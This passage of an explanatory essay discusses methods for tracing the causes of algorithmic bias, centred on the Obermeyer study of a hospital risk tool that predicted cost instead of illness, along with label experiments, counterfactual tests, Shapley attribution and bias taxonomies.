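When Glickman and Sharot trained their network on correct answers instead of people's answers, its bias almost disappeared, so they could trace the bias to the labels. This method works only if someone knows the correct answers, which is possible for a set of faces but not for a pile of CVs. With CVs, analysts can still replace one proxy for the correct answer with another and compare the results.

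The best example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the healthcare study that Mullainathan contrasted with his experiment on CVs. Many US health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so they use software to decide who needs it most. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million Americans a year.

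The researchers studied one widely used tool at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The software did not use race. But among patients whose scores were at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model could fully predict, so a better model would probably raise the share by less.

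The problem was that the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both races. At the median score, for instance, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only these predictions would have found little wrong. However, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of their costs underestimated their needs.

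To test how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models using the same patients, inputs and method, changing only the quantity each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
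| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Since nothing else changed, the label must have caused the difference. The model that predicted illness identified fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters if a hospital runs the programme partly to save money. Choosing a label therefore involves deciding what the programme is for, which data alone can't settle.

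The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Why Black patients cost less

The experiment on labels doesn't explain why less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poorer people may still struggle to find transport, childcare or time off work. Discrimination by doctors and Black patients' distrust of them may also play a part. Some researchers trace this distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Black patients had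 fewer operations and specialist appointments but more emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that they often got care late.

The strongest evidence on this social part comes from an Oakland trial the researchers cite, which randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The trial applied the same method to a social cause by varying the doctor's race and leaving other differences to chance.

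The bias in the hospital's programme thus had both a social and a technical source, and a technical change could remove most of it. But a new label doesn't make it easier for Black patients to see a doctor. Conversely, if equally sick patients had received equal care, cost would have been a much fairer label.

### What researchers have found since

A count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, because patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. Suresh and Guttag note that doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups, so the improved label may still understate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking blood pressure and laboratory results, which also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores.

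Later work suggests that a model's inputs can matter as much as its label. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) reanalysed an artificial version of the hospital data released by Obermeyer's team. They kept cost as the label but removed past spending, age, sex and race from the inputs. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year, and it selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. Past spending helps to predict future spending, but it also reflects unequal access to care, so removing it made the predictions depend on patients' health instead.

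Removing race from a model can also do harm. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* describes a 2024 study of models that predict the risk of colorectal cancer. Records of family history were less reliable for Black participants, so a model that ignored race underestimated their risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the people this model placed in the riskier half, compared with 74.4% when the model included race. The flaw here was in an input rather than in the label, as it was in the hospital data, so a blanket rule about using race would be wrong in one of the two cases.

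Hospitals may be able to find a bad label without millions of records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) presents a method for comparing possible labels. Its developers tested the method on 1,024 patients from the same released data.

### Changing what a model or its user sees

Some audits swap the name on a CV or rewrite a text in another dialect, and keep everything else the same. If the model's answer consistently changes, the name or dialect caused the change. But the audit can't show where the model learned this response, since its training text, its raters and its design could each produce the same result. Researchers have to compare versions of the model to find the source, as Bladon and Bent did when they measured national favouritism before and after fine-tuning.

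A swap can also miss a bias completely. The hospital's software didn't use race, so changing the race on a patient's record would not have changed her score. Such tests rest on the idea of counterfactual fairness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that a decision is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had the person's race been different but all other relevant factors the same. It is hard to decide which factors to hold fixed. If a Black patient had been white all her life, doctors might have spent more on her care, which would have raised her score. Whether the software passes the test depends on whether her past spending should change along with her race.

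When a model advises people, a bad decision may result from the advice or from people's trust in it. Glickman and Sharot separated the two by misleading some participants about whether answers came from an AI or a person. An employer could similarly show recruiters identical rankings and attribute some to software and some to a colleague. If recruiters followed the rankings attributed to software more often, the software's reputation would be influencing them separately from its advice. The test wouldn't show where that reputation came from, which might be advertising, past accuracy or pressure from managers. It also requires deception, which would be hard to justify in a court or welfare office deciding real cases.

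### Comparing runs, years and employers

Restarting a system, as researchers did with the hiring game, can help show whether a preference came from training or from early luck. This inference can fail when a model's uneven reactions push every run in the same direction, as they did with the agents that kept agreeing on the letter M. Analysts also can't restart a real police force or labour market.

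Analysts often compare the years before and after a technology arrived, because they can't observe how the same institution would have developed without it. But other things change at the same time. For example, forecasters on Metaculus moved towards the models' predictions after ChatGPT's release, but by then they also had more information.

A comparison group helps analysts estimate a model's effect. Suppose the gap between men's and women's interview rates grows from 4 to 7 points at companies that adopt a hiring model, and from 4 to 6 points at similar companies that don't. An analyst who looked only at the adopters would attribute all three points to the model, but two of them would probably have appeared anyway. This assumes that the gap would have grown equally in both groups without the model, which may be false if, say, companies adopted it because applications had surged. Even a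 reliable estimate wouldn't prove that the model was biased, since Khan's accurate lending program increased discrimination by making a loan officer's prejudice more effective.

Breaking results down by employer can reveal a local cause. If fifty companies use the same model and only three have a large racial gap, the explanation probably lies in those companies' jobs, applicants or managers. If the gap appears at all fifty but not at similar companies that use other models, the model is the most likely cause. The cause is harder to identify with Pymetrics, which trained a separate model on each client's own employees, so a gap at one position could have come from the client's workforce, Pymetrics' games or both.

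### Keeping the model and changing the institution

An institution can also keep its model and change how people use it. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated this for the hospital, where doctors helped decide which patients to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The doctors' judgement therefore corrected very little of the software's bias, and even that small difference could be due to chance.

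The researchers then kept the original scores and the number of patients enrolled at each score, but filled those places with the patients at that score who had the worst predicted health. This raised the Black share of enrolled patients to 26.9%. Ignoring the original scores and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health overall raised it to 29.2%. Choosing patients differently at each score would therefore have achieved most of the increase that replacing the biased scores could.

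However, the simulated hospital relied on the researchers' own model to predict health. A real hospital would need a similar tool, or doctors who could predict health as well without one. A simulation also can't show whether doctors would follow the new rule.

### When causes interact

The bias at the hospital shrinks if the software predicts illness instead of cost, or if the hospital uses the existing scores differently. It would probably also shrink if Black patients had better access to care. The reductions from each remedy alone could therefore add up to more than the whole bias.

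In a hypothetical example, an employer's hiring model selects men at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for equally qualified women. Its training labels are ratings from recruiters who marked women down, and its design makes it rely too heavily on a few clues to an applicant's sex. The employer tries every combination of original and corrected labels and designs.

| Labels | Gap with the original design | Gap with the corrected design |
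|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' ratings | 20 points | 8 points |
| Corrected labels | 6 points | 0 points |

If the employer corrects the labels first, the gap falls from 20 points to 6, so the labels seem to account for 14 points. If it corrects the design first, the gap falls to 8, and correcting the labels then removes the remaining 8. Likewise, the design seems to account for 12 points if it is corrected first and 6 if it is corrected second.

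The table also shows why the order of corrections matters. Biased labels alone produce a gap of 8 points, and the flawed design alone produces a gap of 6. When the two occur together, the design exaggerates the bias in the labels, which adds another 6 points. Correcting either one removes these additional points, so they count toward the effect of whichever the employer corrects first.

One solution is to average each cause's contribution over the possible orders. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The labels then account for (14 + 8) ÷ 2 = 11 points and the design for (12 + 6) ÷ 2 = 9, which splits the shared 6 points equally. This may be a sensible way to divide a compensation bill between the employer and its vendor, but no experiment could show that 11 is the true figure rather than 14 or 8.

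Analysts may therefore be unable to assign a unique share of the bias to technical causes, but they can determine what would fix it. Correcting the labels leaves a gap of 6 points, correcting the design leaves 8, and correcting both leaves none. If the two corrections cost the same and the employer can afford only one, it should correct the labels.

Sometimes a technical cause and a social one can each account for the entire harm. A Dutch family that the risk model selected would have escaped ruin if the model had not selected it, or if officials had reclaimed only the overpayment. A critic of the model and a critic of the law can therefore each name a change that would have prevented the ruin.

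Real data contain such interactions too. Using past spending as an input made the hospital's predictions of need worse because the model was also trained to predict spending. By contrast, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that extra inputs generally improve predictions if a proxy label differs from the truth only by random noise. Analysts therefore need to specify the label before they ask how much of the problem came from the inputs.

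### Checklists of possible causes

With two possible causes, the employer had to test four combinations, but with five it would have to test 32. Few institutions will test that many, so they need a way to decide which causes to examine first.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of Suresh and Guttag's paper, lists six sources of harm in the order they arise as people build and use a model. The remedies in the table follow from its account of each source.

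| Source | Example | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an accurate image search for "CEO" would show mostly men | Decide whether the results should match the world |
| Representation bias | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China | Collect more pictures from elsewhere |
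| Measurement bias | A model predicts arrests as a proxy for crime | Change the label or the inputs |
| Aggregation bias | One model predicts diabetes complications for everyone, although a standard blood test can mean different things in different ethnic groups | Let the model take group differences into account |
| Evaluation bias | Dark-skinned women appear in only 4.4% of the pictures in a test of face analysis | Use balanced test data and report results for each group |
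| Deployment bias | Judges use a score designed to predict crime to decide the length of a sentence | Change how people use the score |

An engineer can use the list to rule out remedies that won't work. Collecting more data may fix representation bias, but it won't fix measurement bias if the new data have the same flawed labels. The 2021 version adds a seventh source, learning bias, in which a choice about how to train or simplify a model widens the differences between groups. One example is the compressed networks that made more errors about older people.

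*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, offers a broader scheme with three categories. Systemic bias comes from the rules and practices of institutions, and may arise without conscious prejudice if most people follow existing norms. Statistical and computational bias comes from systematic errors in data or modelling. Human bias comes from the way people think, including how they interpret a model's output. At the hospital, unequal access to care was a systemic bias, the choice of cost as a label was a statistical one, and doctors' failure to correct the scores was probably a human one.

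The NIST scheme also covers decisions made before there is any data or model. It divides a system's life into pre-design, design and development, deployment, and testing and evaluation. In pre-design, people decide what the problem is and whether it needs AI. Suresh and Guttag's list is more useful for choosing a repair, because each source of harm belongs to a particular step in building or using the model.

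Other researchers have turned such schemes into questions. One question in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022), which concerns hospital readmissions, is whether the predicted quantity is a suitable proxy for patients' needs. The checklist also covers the problem of irrelevant inputs. For example, one model of stroke risk used colon cancer screening and sinusitis as predictors, although these mostly identify people who use a lot of healthcare.

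A team can use a checklist to decide where to look for causes, but not to measure how much each one contributes. Even if the hospital had ticked all three of NIST's categories, it would have needed the experiment to learn that changing the label could remove most of the bias.

### Missing answers, closed data and changing models

All of these methods need a measure of the harm, but often nobody has recorded the correct outcome. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) tested models against records of which patients returned to hospital. Those records may leave out patients who needed to return but stayed at home, or who went to a hospital in another state. They probably leave out disadvantaged patients more often, so a model that underestimates those patients' needs could appear accurate.

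Crime is harder still to measure, because nobody knows how many offences go undetected. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data on 25,918 felony cases from one US county to study whether a risk model should consider where an arrest took place. They simulated future crime under a range of assumptions. Suppose two people have the same age and number of past arrests, but one was arrested in a heavily policed area. That person may have committed fewer offences, because police there catch more of them. If so, leaving out location improves predictions of crime, even though it worsens predictions of arrest. Including location is better if people in heavily policed areas offend sufficiently more than others with the same record, but arrest data can't show which assumption is right.

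Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome where possible, for at least a small sample. An employer could do this by hiring a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model had rejected, but a court can't measure all the crimes that a sample of defendants commit.

Companies often keep private the data that analysts need to identify a cause. Obermeyer and colleagues could test their explanation because they had the software's inputs, its outputs and the quantity it predicted. Outsiders who see only the outputs may prove that a gap exists, but they have to guess at its cause. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight leading US health insurers declined to comment on the findings, and that the study did not identify the software or its developer. The researchers offered free help to remove bias from other health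 algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, from the NIHCM foundation, which funded them, but they can help only if a company accepts.

Even a sound result can go out of date. The hospital's records covered 2013 to 2015, and the study appeared in 2019. By then, a vendor could have changed the label, the inputs or the whole model. Chatbot makers now release new models every few months, and if one updates its model during a before-and-after study, the analyst may not be able to tell whether the update or the change being studied caused the difference. Saving a copy of the model avoids this problem, but customers who use a model over the internet usually can't save one. They have to rely on the vendor to keep old versions available, or repeat their tests after every update.
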